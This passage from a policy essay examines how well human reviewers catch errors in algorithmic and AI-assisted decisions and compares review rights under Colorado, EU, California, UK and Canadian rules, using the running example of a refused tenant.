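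*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One explanation is that people who are weaker at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI's advice. The average covers very different tasks, and the experiments date from before mid-2023, so few involved advice from modern language models.

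*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those who could use a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only conventional resources, and the difference was not statistically significant. Access to the model hardly improved the physicians' scores, even though the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group without it.

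A later trial had better results with a more structured process. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 clinicians a customised version of GPT-4 that compared its own analysis with theirs and criticised both. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 85% when they saw the AI's opinion before forming their own, and 82% when they saw it afterwards. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of clinicians who used it. The two trials used the same written cases and scoring scheme, so the process design probably explains much of the improvement. But the clinicians did not outperform the model, and GPT-4 is far weaker than the systems available in late 2026. As systems make fewer errors, reviewers have fewer to correct and more opportunities to replace a correct output with a wrong one.

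### People who correct errors

Some officials do resist wrong outputs. The clearest field study is *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020), which examined child-welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. These workers see a risk score based on government records when they decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault had made some of the scores wrong, and the study found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval.

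The workers knew what the caller had reported, which the score did not take into account, so they could notice when a frightening report had an oddly low score, or the reverse. De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a score as wrong if it differed from the one the tool should have produced. Their study showed that the workers partly compensated for a malfunction, but not that they judged children's actual risk better than a working tool would.

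Cheng and colleagues later studied hotline workers in the same county, as Lee and colleagues report. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases were sent for investigation, but the workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. Discretion had the opposite effect in Kentucky, where a reform gave judges a default bail recommendation based on risk scores. Albright found that judges overrode it in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. Together, these results show that a power to override can reduce or increase a disparity, though neither measures how many individual decisions were correct.

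Admissions officers also held to their own judgement in an experiment by Lee and colleagues on 19,545 real applications to a selective American university. The researchers built two models that were about equally accurate but gave over 70% of applicants different scores on a ten-point scale. They showed officers a score from one of the two models, chosen at random. Showing officers the higher of an applicant's two scores did not make admission meaningfully more likely, even when the models disagreed substantially.

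This is reassuring for anyone worried that a person's future might depend on an arbitrary choice of software. But the officers always saw one of the two scores, so the experiment cannot show what they would have done without one. It also doesn't show that they made good decisions. They were freer to ignore the score because they had essays and recommendation letters, and the university didn't use any score as a cut-off. An officer with six minutes for each claim and a prefilled refusal would be much less free to do so.

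### What makes correction more likely

Information from outside the system helps explain who corrects errors, but it is not enough by itself.

| Study | What people knew that the system did not | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Nothing about the applicants | The system's gender bias changed their choices |
| Wilson and colleagues | Nothing that separated the qualified candidates | Their choices largely reproduced the system's bias |
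| De-Arteaga and colleagues | What the caller had reported | They followed wrong scores less often |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Contextual information about the patient, in some cases | This information improved performance, but AI predictions did not |
| Angelova, Dobbie and Yang | Further facts about the case | About one judge in ten overrode the algorithm well |
| Viñas and colleagues | Whether the patients recovered | They kept believing the wrong classification |

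People must also recognise which information matters. The hotline workers could compare a score with the report, and they handled similar reports regularly. Viñas's doctors had to spot a pattern in a series of recoveries, which is much harder than noticing a mismatch in one file. Similarly, a benefits officer can more easily notice that the software says a tenant earned £2,400 in March when her payslip says £1,200 than that scores are too high for everyone who has recently moved house.

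Software can make its answers easier to check by showing where they came from. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) describes a tool, developed with court staff, for lawsuits in which the defendant never responded. In these cases, a court must still check that the claimant's papers meet the legal requirements. The tool assesses each requirement and cites passages and tables from the original filings so that the user can verify its recommendation.

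For requirements that involved searching through many documents, the largest reductions with AI help were 62% in errors and 34% in time, compared with people working alone. The comparison measures the person and the tool together, so it does not show how many of the tool's mistakes the users caught.

A quotation from the file lets a reviewer check an output against the evidence, which an explanation of the system's reasoning may not. Research summarised in *Unequal Uncertainty* suggests that explanations make people more likely to accept an output whether or not it is correct. A fluent explanation of why a tenant's income looks too high may persuade an officer, whereas a link to the payslip lets him see that it belongs to someone else. Even good citations would not alert him to evidence the tool omitted, such as an employer's letter.

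Another approach is to warn people about particular outputs. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 physicians trained in AI, who assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true effect could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

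The trial does not separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. The warnings also worked because they were informative, and informative warnings may be harder to produce when models share a blind spot. An officer who sees a green light on a wrong output may check it less carefully than he would with no light.

Another common suggestion is that reviewers record an opinion before seeing the AI's output, but the evidence for it is mixed. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who gave their own opinion first. The AI was mostly better than the clinicians, so its influence usually helped. A recorded first opinion is more useful as evidence of who decided than as a way to improve accuracy.

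The order also affected the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the system's list of possible diagnoses contained all three of the clinician's initial suggestions 48% of the time when the clinician went first, but only 3% when the AI did. The clinician's answer had apparently influenced the system's supposedly independent opinion. A council that asks a language model to check an officer's draft refusal could get agreement for the same reason. The council should have the model assess the claim before showing it the draft.

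### Recruiters and insurance doctors

Experiments usually give participants time to look at every case, but employers may not give their reviewers that time. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* is based on evidence from over 30 employers who spoke to the regulator voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. The employers generally said that their hiring managers had to look at candidates' scores and make the selections themselves. But the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. Employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when many people applied.

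The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company with about 10,000 applications for 100 roles. Spending three minutes on each application would take managers 500 hours. They therefore have a reason to start at the top of the list, and once they have filled the roles they gain little from reading the rest. The ICO found the conflict between efficiency and real human involvement most noticeable when employers rejected people.

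The ICO did not audit these employers or examine outcomes, so its findings do not show how many rejected candidates deserved an interview. Employers who volunteered may also have been more confident in their practices than others. Still, the findings reveal a problem that the laboratory studies miss, which is that a manager who is able to spot a wrong score may never open the application.

Records from the health insurer Cigna suggest that its doctors paid even less attention to individual cases. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) describes a system that compared patients' diagnoses with the tests and treatments Cigna covered for them. When the two did not match, the system passed the claim to a company doctor to sign the denial. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000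 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took about ten seconds to submit 50 denials at once, so the average does not mean that a doctor looked at each claim for a second. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the system helped speed up payments for common, low-cost procedures, did not use AI, and applied only after treatment, so it did not deny anyone care.

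A denial can still leave a patient with the bill for a test they have already had. Whether the system used AI matters little in judging the doctors' review, because nobody can assess a patient's medical circumstances as quickly as the doctors signed the denials. Many of the denials may have been correct under Cigna's coverage rules, but if so, that was because of the rules and the software, and the doctors' review added almost nothing.

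### Evidence on later review

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies and argued that most relied on people for oversight that research suggested they could not do well. Green also warned that a human overseer can make a faulty tool look acceptable. He proposed that agencies be required to justify using an algorithm, and to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve it.

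Later research supports his demand for evidence more strongly than his general pessimism. Hotline workers, a few judges, and clinicians with a well-designed tool all did better than a general rule about human weakness would predict. But those results depended on the task, the information and the design of the process, so a council cannot assume that its own officers would do as well.

The evidence applies less directly to people who review a decision after it is made, because the hotline workers, judges, recruiters and insurance doctors in these studies were all making or signing the original decision. People who monitor a system are somewhat closer to later reviewers. According to Lee and colleagues, Sele and Chugunova found that human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

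A second officer who reopens the tenant's claim would have one advantage over most of the people in these studies, because the tenant can send him new evidence. But he would also see both the score of 82 and a colleague's refusal, and he may count them as two separate reasons to doubt her even if the colleague relied only on the score.

A council could measure this effect with old refusals that it knows to be wrong. It could give half its reviewers the complete file and the other half the same evidence without the score or the first officer's conclusion. If the second group corrected many more refusals, the council would have good reason to hide both from reviewers until they had formed their own view.

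## Review at the request of the person affected

Under most rights to review, even an able reviewer can help the refused tenant only if she asks for a review. She has to learn that software played a part in the refusal, find out the reasons, and send a request with any evidence she has. Someone then has to reopen the claim soon enough for a new decision to help her, apply a standard that allows a different result, and correct any wrong data before it damages her next claim too.

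### A fresh decision, or a check that the first was reasonable

Suppose the tenant's employer paid her twice in March by mistake, and the officer takes the extra payment on her payslips for a pay rise and refuses her claim. A reviewer who decides the claim afresh can ring the employer, learn of the mistake and award the benefit. A reviewer who checks only whether the first decision was reasonable will let the refusal stand, because a sensible officer could have reached it on those payslips.

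English law uses both standards. A tribunal that hears a housing-benefit appeal can decide the claim again, while a judge in judicial review mainly asks whether the council acted lawfully and rationally.

The choice of standard matters more when the officer had an AI output. If a tool is right nine times in ten, following it looks reasonable even when it is wrong, so a reviewer who looks only for unreasonable conduct will uphold most of the wrong refusals that a high score supported. The reviewer will also normally consider only the evidence the officer had, which would exclude a later letter from the employer. This lighter check is quicker, and it makes sense where the first decision-maker saw something the reviewer cannot, such as an interview. When both people work from the same file, the reviewer has little reason to defer.

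### Colorado's right to review

In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in the United States, but legislators replaced it before it took effect. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists what they dropped, including a duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, a risk management programme and annual impact assessments. Those duties would have helped people who never complain. The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 and relies more on the person affected to act.

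If a tool materially influenced an adverse decision, the act passed by the Colorado General Assembly entitles the person affected to instructions for correcting wrong personal data and, to the extent commercially reasonable, to "meaningful human review and reconsideration". Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner point out that an organisation cannot escape the act just by having a human look at each output before deciding.

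The reviewer must be trained for the job and have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. They must consider the relevant primary evidence available, and must not default to the system's output. They also need enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limits and the main factors behind it.

The requirement to look at primary evidence suggests that the reviewer should decide the case afresh. The draft rules that the state's Department of Law published in August 2026 were narrower. According to Duane Morris, they described two types of review. If the tool may have malfunctioned, the organisation corrects the fault and repeats the process. If the person sends new evidence, the reviewer considers whether it changes the result. Neither type clearly helps someone who says the tool worked and the file was complete, but the officer misread it. The act's wording covers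 that person, and it should prevail if the rules conflict with it.

The phrase "commercially reasonable" is the main limit on the right. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the final rules, which the department adopted on 19 November, list factors for deciding whether a review meets this standard. They include the potential harm to the person, the cost of the review, its technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. A company that declines a review on these grounds must support its refusal with specific evidence.

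The time reviews take depends heavily on how many people ask for one. If an employer has rejected 480 applicants and each review takes half an hour, it would need 240 hours if they all asked. If only 5% asked, it would need 12 hours, which it would struggle to call unreasonable.

### The refused tenant in Colorado

As Mondaq reported, the department thinks the act does not bind local government. Suppose instead that the tenant lives in Denver, where a private charity runs a rent-support scheme with the same software. Under the August draft, the act covers a similar organisation that gives grants to home buyers. The act exempts fraud-prevention technology, so suppose too that the charity uses the score to assess claims and not to prevent fraud.

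The charity must tell her about the software before using it, but a prominent public notice is enough, such as a link beside the application form, which she may well miss. After refusing her, the charity has 30 days to send her a plain-language description of the decision and the software's part in it, with an explanation of her rights.

The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), required this letter to describe the role of any human reviewers and give specific reasons, so a reference to "internal standards" would not be enough. If a score was among the principal reasons, the letter had to state the score and identify the personal data behind it. One of the department's examples is a renter with a risk score of 82 out of 100 for property damage. The tenant would learn from such a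 letter that she also scored 82 and that her wages were part of the reason.

She could then have the wage figure corrected. But the act does not require an organisation to correct opinions, predictions or scores, so the charity could correct the wage figure and leave the 82 on file. She therefore needs the review as well, and sends her employer's letter with the request.

Under the draft, the charity would have 10 days to confirm receipt and 45 days from her request to finish the review. Whenever feasible, the reviewer would have to be someone who did not make the first decision and does not work under the person who did. He could not use any automated decision-making tool. That ban would keep a second score from swaying him, but it might also stop him from using software to find the relevant page in a long file. His answer would have to give reasons specific to her evidence, so he could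 not simply reply that the software rates claims like hers as risky.

If the charity takes the full 30 days to write, the tenant takes two weeks to ask and the review takes the full 45 days, she waits 89 days, during which nearly three months' rent comes due. The draft would also suspend the adverse outcome during the review where possible. This would keep payments going for someone whose existing support the charity is cutting, but it would do little for a new applicant, since suspending a refusal does not pay her rent.

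The charity could also decline to review her claim. The draft presumed that review was reasonable when someone faced a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. Housing is a basic need, but the charity could argue that the harm is reversible because it can pay her arrears later. She could answer that an eviction is much harder to reverse. The presumption would protect people in her position better if it required only severe harm.

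### Platform workers in the EU

The EU's Platform Work Directive gives a firmer right to a narrower group, people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. If a delivery platform suspends a courier's account after software flags her for late deliveries, Article 11 requires the platform to give her written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect, even if she doesn't ask. She can discuss the reasons with a contact person and request a review, and the platform must send a substantiated written reply within two weeks.

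If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, compensate her. It must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future, if necessary by changing the software or no longer using it. One courier's complaint can therefore protect others who never complained, which Colorado's right to review does not guarantee. The directive has no exception for reviews that are commercially unreasonable. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) adds that the directive bans firing by algorithm, so a human should take part before a platform dismisses anyone.

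A directive has to become national law before a worker can normally rely on it against a private company. Only four of the 27 member states (Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia) met the deadline of 2 December 2026. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), which cites a count by the news site EUobserver, adds that about ten others had finished consultations or published work plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive.

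Eight states, including Germany, had not even published a draft by late November, according to Human Rights Watch. The European Commission can take late states to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers. Such fines put pressure on governments but do not restore a suspended courier's account.

### A duty to corroborate, and a right to an explanation

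California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, requires employers to have a human corroborate disciplinary decisions and dismissals that rest primarily on an automated system. The duty does not depend on a request, so it also protects workers who do not know about the software or would never have asked for a review.

But corroboration is part of the employer's own decision. If software marks a warehouse worker as slow and a manager wrongly counts the worker's dentist appointment as an absence, SB 947 does not entitle the worker to have someone else review the decision. Corroborating also differs from deciding afresh, because a manager who looks for evidence to support a dismissal will often find some, even if someone with an open mind would have kept the worker.

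Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives the affected person a right only to an explanation. If the tenant's council were in the EU, she could take that explanation to a tribunal, but a rejected job applicant may have nowhere to take it. The right is also hard to use before organisations have decided which of their systems are high-risk. The main duties for listed uses do not apply until December 2027.

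| Law | Who must act first | What a human must do | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | The organisation sends a letter, then the person asks | Re-examine the decision, if commercially reasonable | A reconsidered decision |
| Platform Work Directive | The platform gives reasons, then the worker asks | Review the decision | A reasoned reply, and correction or compensation if the decision infringed her rights |
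| California SB 947 | The employer | Corroborate a dismissal or discipline that rests primarily on an automated system | A checked decision, but no second look |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person | Nothing beyond providing the explanation | An explanation |

### Why the reviewer must be independent

A review, like the second check of a biometric match, adds little if the second person trusts the first. Suppose the charity's software wrongly recommends refusing 100 people, and each person who checks a claim misses 40% of such errors. The first officer catches 60 and wrongly refuses the other 40. If all 40 ask for a review, and the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the officer's, the reviewer misses 40% of them, which leaves 16 wrong refusals. If the reviewer always follows the officer, all 40 remain.

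Most reviewers probably fall between these extremes. If the reviewer follows the officer in half the cases and judges the rest independently, he catches 12 of the 40 errors and leaves 28. The result also depends on how many people ask, so the table shows how many wrong refusals remain if all 40 people request a review and if only ten do.

| Reviewer | All 40 ask | Only 10 ask |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first officer | 16 | 34 |
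| Follows the first officer half the time | 28 | 37 |
| Always follows the first officer | 40 | 40 |

A partly independent reviewer whom everyone approaches corrects more errors than a fully independent one whom few people approach. A law that sets detailed requirements for who the reviewer should be, but does little to help people find one, may be improving the less important part of the process.

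Two people can also make the same mistakes without influencing each other, because some errors are hard for anyone to see. Suppose half of the software's errors are easy to spot, so that each person misses only 10% of them, and half are hard, so that each misses 70%. Each person still misses 40% overall, but both miss 1% of the easy errors and 49% of the hard ones, which is 25% of the total instead of 16%. A different reviewer with the same incomplete file will tend to miss what the officer missed. The employer's letter can make a hard error easy to spot, so letting the person send new evidence may help more than changing the reviewer.

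Colorado's draft separated the reviewer from the first decision-maker and protected the reviewer from retaliation and pressure by senior managers. These rules remove some reasons to agree with the officer, but the reviewer would still see the refusal and the score unless the charity withheld them at first. The act seems to allow that, because it requires the reviewer to have enough information to understand the output but does not say the reviewer must read it first.

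### What a person needs in order to contest

A letter that explains a score may not help anyone challenge it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* proves this for three common explanation techniques, one of which describes a small change that would have altered the result. Suppose the charity's cut-off is 80, and the tenant learns that one more month at her address would have lowered her score from 82 to 79. A month should hardly decide a claim, so the software has probably misjudged either her or an otherwise identical tenant with the extra month. But perhaps both should have scored above 80, so the explanation doesn't show that her own result was wrong.

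The paper argues that people should instead have access to the kinds of evidence that would justify reversing a decision. The tenant should see the data the software held about her, be able to submit facts it did not use, and have a limited chance to try different inputs. If she replaced the doubled wage with the real one and her score fell below the cut-off, she would have shown that she qualifies by the charity's own method.

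Finally, she should learn whether equally good models give different answers in her case. Suppose the developer could have produced ten such models by varying arbitrary settings, and seven would refuse her and three would accept her. Whichever answer her data support, at least three of the ten are wrong about her, so a developer who picks one at random has at least a 30% chance of picking a wrong one.

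That is a good reason to distrust the score, but it does not mean that her refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong. If refusal is the right answer, the seven models that refuse her are all right, and only the three that would have accepted her are wrong. The figure measures how arbitrary the choice of model was, so she still needs evidence about her own claim.

Colorado's act helps her access the data and gives her a chance to add evidence, but it does not require trial inputs or a comparison with other models. The paper concedes that these could be expensive and expose proprietary information.

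### People who never ask

An organisation in Colorado has to judge for itself whether its software influenced a decision enough to require a letter. If the charity concludes that its officer gave the score hardly any weight, it will send an ordinary refusal. The tenant then has no reason to ask about software, and if the charity judged wrongly, nobody outside it is likely to find out.

To make it easy for people who do get a letter to request a review, the August draft required a labelled link to the instructions and a way to submit requests at any time, and it banned retaliation. Some people will still not ask, because they assume the refusal is correct or have already found help elsewhere.

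Colorado may never learn how many people request review or how many of those requests succeed. From January 2028 the attorney general must report every year on enforcement actions and on the periods allowed for correcting violations, but the act does not require a count of requests or their outcomes. A low number of requests could mean that the decisions were good or that the letters people received were confusing. The state could start to tell these apart by having a reviewer re-examine a random sample of refusals that nobody challenged. If the reviewer overturned as large a share of these as of the challenged refusals, many people who needed review would not be getting it.

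### Enforcement, and the federal case against it

If the charity ignores the tenant's request, the act gives her no right to sue. Only the attorney general can enforce it. If he thinks the organisation can fix the violation, he must first give it 60 days to do so, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for this work in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. Existing staff can help, and the act applies for only half of that year, but the sum suggests that legislators did not expect many investigations.

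The department has also said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt. Crenshaw, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that this promise is undefined and does not bind the department, and asks for at least a year's delay instead. The policy is also a problem for the tenant, because a charity that honestly but wrongly decides it owes her no review has not committed an egregious or intentional violation.

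The attorney general cannot yet enforce the act. The AI company xAI has sued to stop Colorado's legislation, and the US Justice Department joined the case in April 2026. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has until 17 December, 28 days after the final rules are adopted, to ask the court to block the act. The attorney general must then wait until 14 days after the court rules on that request. The act still takes effect on 1 January, so organisations will have a legal duty to review decisions before anyone can enforce it.

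The wording of the court's order may matter to people refused during this period. *Automated Decisions: State Requirements And Federal Challenges* (2026), a legal briefing, describes the order as covering any violation that occurs up to the end of the 14 days. If so, the attorney general could never act against the charity for wrongly denying the tenant a review in January, even if xAI lost.

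## Proportionate safeguards when a human already takes part

If an officer has considered a claim and a colleague then reviews the refusal, the council pays for two human judgements on one file. Whether that is proportionate depends on what the second judgement adds and costs. Colorado grants review of AI-assisted decisions only where it is commercially reasonable. An early draft of the Council of Europe's treaty would have let states restrict the right only where necessary and proportionate. The UK offers its safeguards only to people who have had decisions made about them without meaningful human involvement.

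### Objections to a second look, and the replies

Opponents of wider review argue that the officer read the tenant's payslips and weighed the score of 82 before refusing, so a colleague reviewing the decision would mostly repeat his work.

But the officer may have looked at little besides the score. Defenders of the UK rule can answer that this does not count as meaningful involvement, so the law treats his refusal as solely automated and gives the tenant the safeguards anyway. However, the council makes that classification itself, at least at first. If it misjudges its own process, as employers in the ICO's recruitment evidence appeared to do, it may never tell the tenant that she can ask for a person to intervene.

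Opponents of a second human review also point to ordinary appeals. Their argument is good for housing benefit in England, where a tribunal can decide the claim afresh. The judge can notice that the employer paid the tenant twice in March without knowing about the software's score. A rejected job applicant usually has no such appeal. Even a good tribunal corrects only the claim in front of it. If the software treats every double payment as a pay rise, and the refusal letter mentions only "wages above the limit", nobody at the hearing has reason to suspect the same mistake in other files. This is a stronger argument for telling people what the software did than for having a second officer review their case.

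A broad duty could also discourage useful tools. Suppose a council's officers would wrongly refuse payments to 1,600 people a year without a risk score and 1,000 with one. If using the score obliges the council to offer reviews it cannot afford, it may stop using the score, and 600 more people a year would be refused money they are owed.

This objection is reasonable against a duty that applies only when software is used, but not against housing-benefit reconsideration, which covers every refusal and so gives a council no reason to avoid using scores. Legislators unwilling to provide review of every refusal could still attach lighter duties, such as notice and reasons, to the use of a tool, and make review depend on how badly the decision could hurt someone.

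### The reward for a nominal human

A rule that exempts any decision involving a human from safeguards can give organisations a reason to hire people who contribute nothing to the decision. Suppose a council's software refuses 20,000 claims a year with no officer involved, and 1,000 of the claimants ask for a human to intervene. At 20 minutes each, the interventions take about 333 hours.

The council could instead pay staff to confirm every refusal on a screen, which would take 167 hours at 30 seconds a claim. If nobody questioned the arrangement, the council would owe no interventions, so it would have halved the work by adding a person who does nothing useful. This saves time as long as each confirmation takes less than a minute. If officers spent 20 minutes on every claim, they would need 6,667 hours, and the council would get the same exemption.

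The word "meaningful" is supposed to stop organisations from adding a token reviewer to qualify for the exemption, but it works only if someone checks what the reviewer does. A regulator could make the exemption depend on evidence, such as how long officers spend on each file and how many planted errors they catch. Legislators could also reduce the incentive to add a token reviewer by requiring notice and reasons whether or not a human took part.

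Abolishing the exemption altogether would also remove an incentive for organisations to involve people meaningfully in every decision. An organisation that genuinely qualifies for the exemption has someone consider each claimant's case carefully, even if the claimant would never ask for a review.

### "Solely" or "predominantly"

The House of Lords debated this choice while considering the bill that became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The bill relaxed the rules on automated decisions. The Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* warned that people would lose the right not to have computers alone make significant decisions about them, unless the decision used "special category" data, such as information about health. Critics wanted the remaining safeguards to cover more decisions. The Open Data Institute (ODI) had already said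 it wanted a previous government's bill to cover partly automated ones.

In December 2024 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed extending the safeguards to "predominantly" automated decisions. He told the committee that the ICO had recommended something more radical in 2021, according to the official record, Hansard's *Grand Committee* (2024). Baroness Kidron, who had signed the amendment, said it would stop organisations escaping their duties by adding trivial human elements.

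Baroness Jones, for the government, replied that predominantly automated decisions would already include meaningful human involvement and so did not need these safeguards. Viscount Camrose, a Conservative, also preferred a binary rule, but he accepted that such a rule depended entirely on a robust definition of the human's role. Clement-Jones objected that a decision without meaningful involvement could still be called predominantly automated. He did not put the amendment to a vote in committee.

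He returned to it in January 2025. The text published by the UK Parliament changed only one word, from "solely" to "predominantly", which it did not define. Lord Vallance, the minister who answered, said the change could leave organisations unsure when the safeguards applied and deter them from using systems with significant benefits (Hansard, *Report (1st Day) (Continued)*, 2025). He said the bill already dealt with rubber-stamping by requiring human involvement to be meaningful. A month later, delli Santi's *Briefing* (2025), written for the Open Rights Group, asked the House of Commons to extend the rights to partly automated decisions, but the Act kept "solely".

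The two sides were partly discussing different cases. The trivial human involvement that Kidron described is the officer's role in the one-click version of the tenant's case, which the government's definition does cover. The amendment would have added protection in the weighed version, where an officer considers the file but gives the score most of the weight. Neither side explained at any length why the tenant in that version does or does not need another human to review the decision. The best reason to include her is that nobody outside the council can easily tell the two versions apart, and "predominantly" would have covered her in both.

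Vallance was right that the word is vague, as is "primarily relies" in California's SB 947, but the government's test is vague too. Lord Knight, a Labour peer, had asked in committee how an organisation could judge case by case whether its human involvement was meaningful, knowing that someone might later disagree. Vallance also gave no example of a tool that wider safeguards would have deterred organisations from using.

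Ministers can still change what counts as meaningful human involvement by regulation. Viscount Colville feared in committee that a minister might use this power to approve the nominal involvement of a person who lacked the competence or time to be an effective safeguard. Vallance gave a more encouraging example of how the bill's powers could be used, which was to set a deadline for organisations to provide human intervention when someone asks for it.

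Some assisted decisions may still fall under the UK rules if the software's output itself counts as a decision. The law firm Wiggin reports that the ICO's draft guidance defines "decision" broadly, to include a conclusion that may "impact or influence actions taken". The tenant's score is arguably such a conclusion, and no human helped to calculate it. If the score itself had a sufficiently significant effect on her, she could use the reasoning in SCHUFA to argue that the software had made a decision before the officer made his.

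### The ICO's figures

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, estimates the costs of some parts of the UK regime, but it measures the effect of the regulator's guidance, not the cost of human review.

The main cost the ICO quantifies is the time spent reading the guidance. A manager costing £35 an hour, including overheads, would need three hours and ten minutes to read it, which comes to £111 per organisation. The ICO calls this a conservative lower bound, because large organisations will need several teams to read the guidance. If one person read it at each of the 44,000 businesses that the ICO estimates use automated decision-making, the total would be about £4.9 million.

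The assessment also lists savings of £4.7 million a year in legal advice, but one of its footnotes attributes these to the Act and not to the guidance, so they should not be set against the reading cost. The assessment mentions the time that organisations may spend answering people's requests but gives no figure for it, so it can't show whether reviewing assisted decisions would cost too much.

Some figures give an indication of how many decisions the present rule leaves out. Only 1% of UK businesses handling digitised data reported using automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO says that many organisations describe their systems as "decision support" because a person stays involved. In financial services, only 2% of the uses that involve automated decision-making are fully autonomous. The Public Law Project has counted at least 55 automated tools in public authorities, ten of which make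 decisions about legal rights, entitlements or something similarly significant.

Extending the safeguards to assisted decisions would therefore protect many more people, which strengthens the case for doing it but also makes the cost a greater concern.

The assessment also cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, and 67% said they checked them significantly. About one in six therefore reported checking outputs, but not significantly. Some of those outputs will have nothing to do with decisions about people, but a regulator looking for nominal human involvement could reasonably start with these organisations.

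### Canada's scale of impact

Canada's federal government first considers how much harm a decision could do. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets rules for systems that federal departments use in decisions affecting people's rights, privileges or interests. A department cannot avoid these rules by adding an officer to the process. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that they apply when a system gives an officer a score, a recommendation or a summary of someone's file, and even when software sorts applications by complexity using criteria that the software itself has set. The rules do not cover spam filters or software that only applies an age limit set by law.

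If a Canadian federal department handled the tenant's claim, the directive would cover all four versions of her case. What the department had to do would depend on the system's impact level. Officials work this out with a questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which considers rights, health and economic interests, and also how long a decision lasts and whether it can be reversed. The 2023 text of the directive includes these requirements:

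| Level | Likely effects | Who may make the final decision | Training for staff | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system alone | None | Nobody |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system alone | Documentation | Nobody |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A human | Documentation and courses | The department's deputy head |
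| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | A human | Recurring courses, with proof of completion | The Treasury Board |

The requirements for public notice and outside expert review also get stricter as the level rises. At the lowest level, a department need only publish a general explanation of common results, but at the higher levels it must include an explanation with any decision to refuse someone a benefit.

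At levels I and II, the approach removes the incentive to involve a human in name only, because doing so earns a department no exemption. At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision, but the directive sets no minimum for the attention that person gives it, which creates a temptation to keep the review cursory. A trained officer who spends six minutes on each file could satisfy the wording.

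Each level also applies to a whole system rather than to each person it assesses. A refusal may inconvenience one claimant for a month and leave another without a home, but if the same software assessed both, the same requirements apply. A department that placed its rent-support tool at level II could let the software refuse both claimants without human involvement.

The directive also does not create a right to human review. It requires departments to tell people about any recourse they already have. A clear explanation and directions to the tribunal may be enough for someone with a good route of appeal, but someone with no appeal gets only the explanation.

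Colville told the Lords that by May 2024 Canadian departments had disclosed only 21 models, although a research organisation had found more than 300 in use across the government. The departments may not have broken the rules, since the directive excludes research projects, the tax agency and most systems that predate April 2020. Even so, a duty that formally covers every assisted decision protects few people if departments do not report their systems.

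European regulators accept that the effort put into oversight should match the risk. Article 14 of the AI Act applies only to high-risk systems, and the EDPS (2026) recommends formal, fail-safe oversight for high-risk processing and lighter arrangements for other processing.

### 20,000 refusals

The cost argument depends on figures like those in this invented example. A council's officers, helped by a risk score, refuse 20,000 claims in a year, and 1,000 of the refusals are wrong. Each review takes 20 minutes, and the reviewer catches half of the wrong refusals he reviews.

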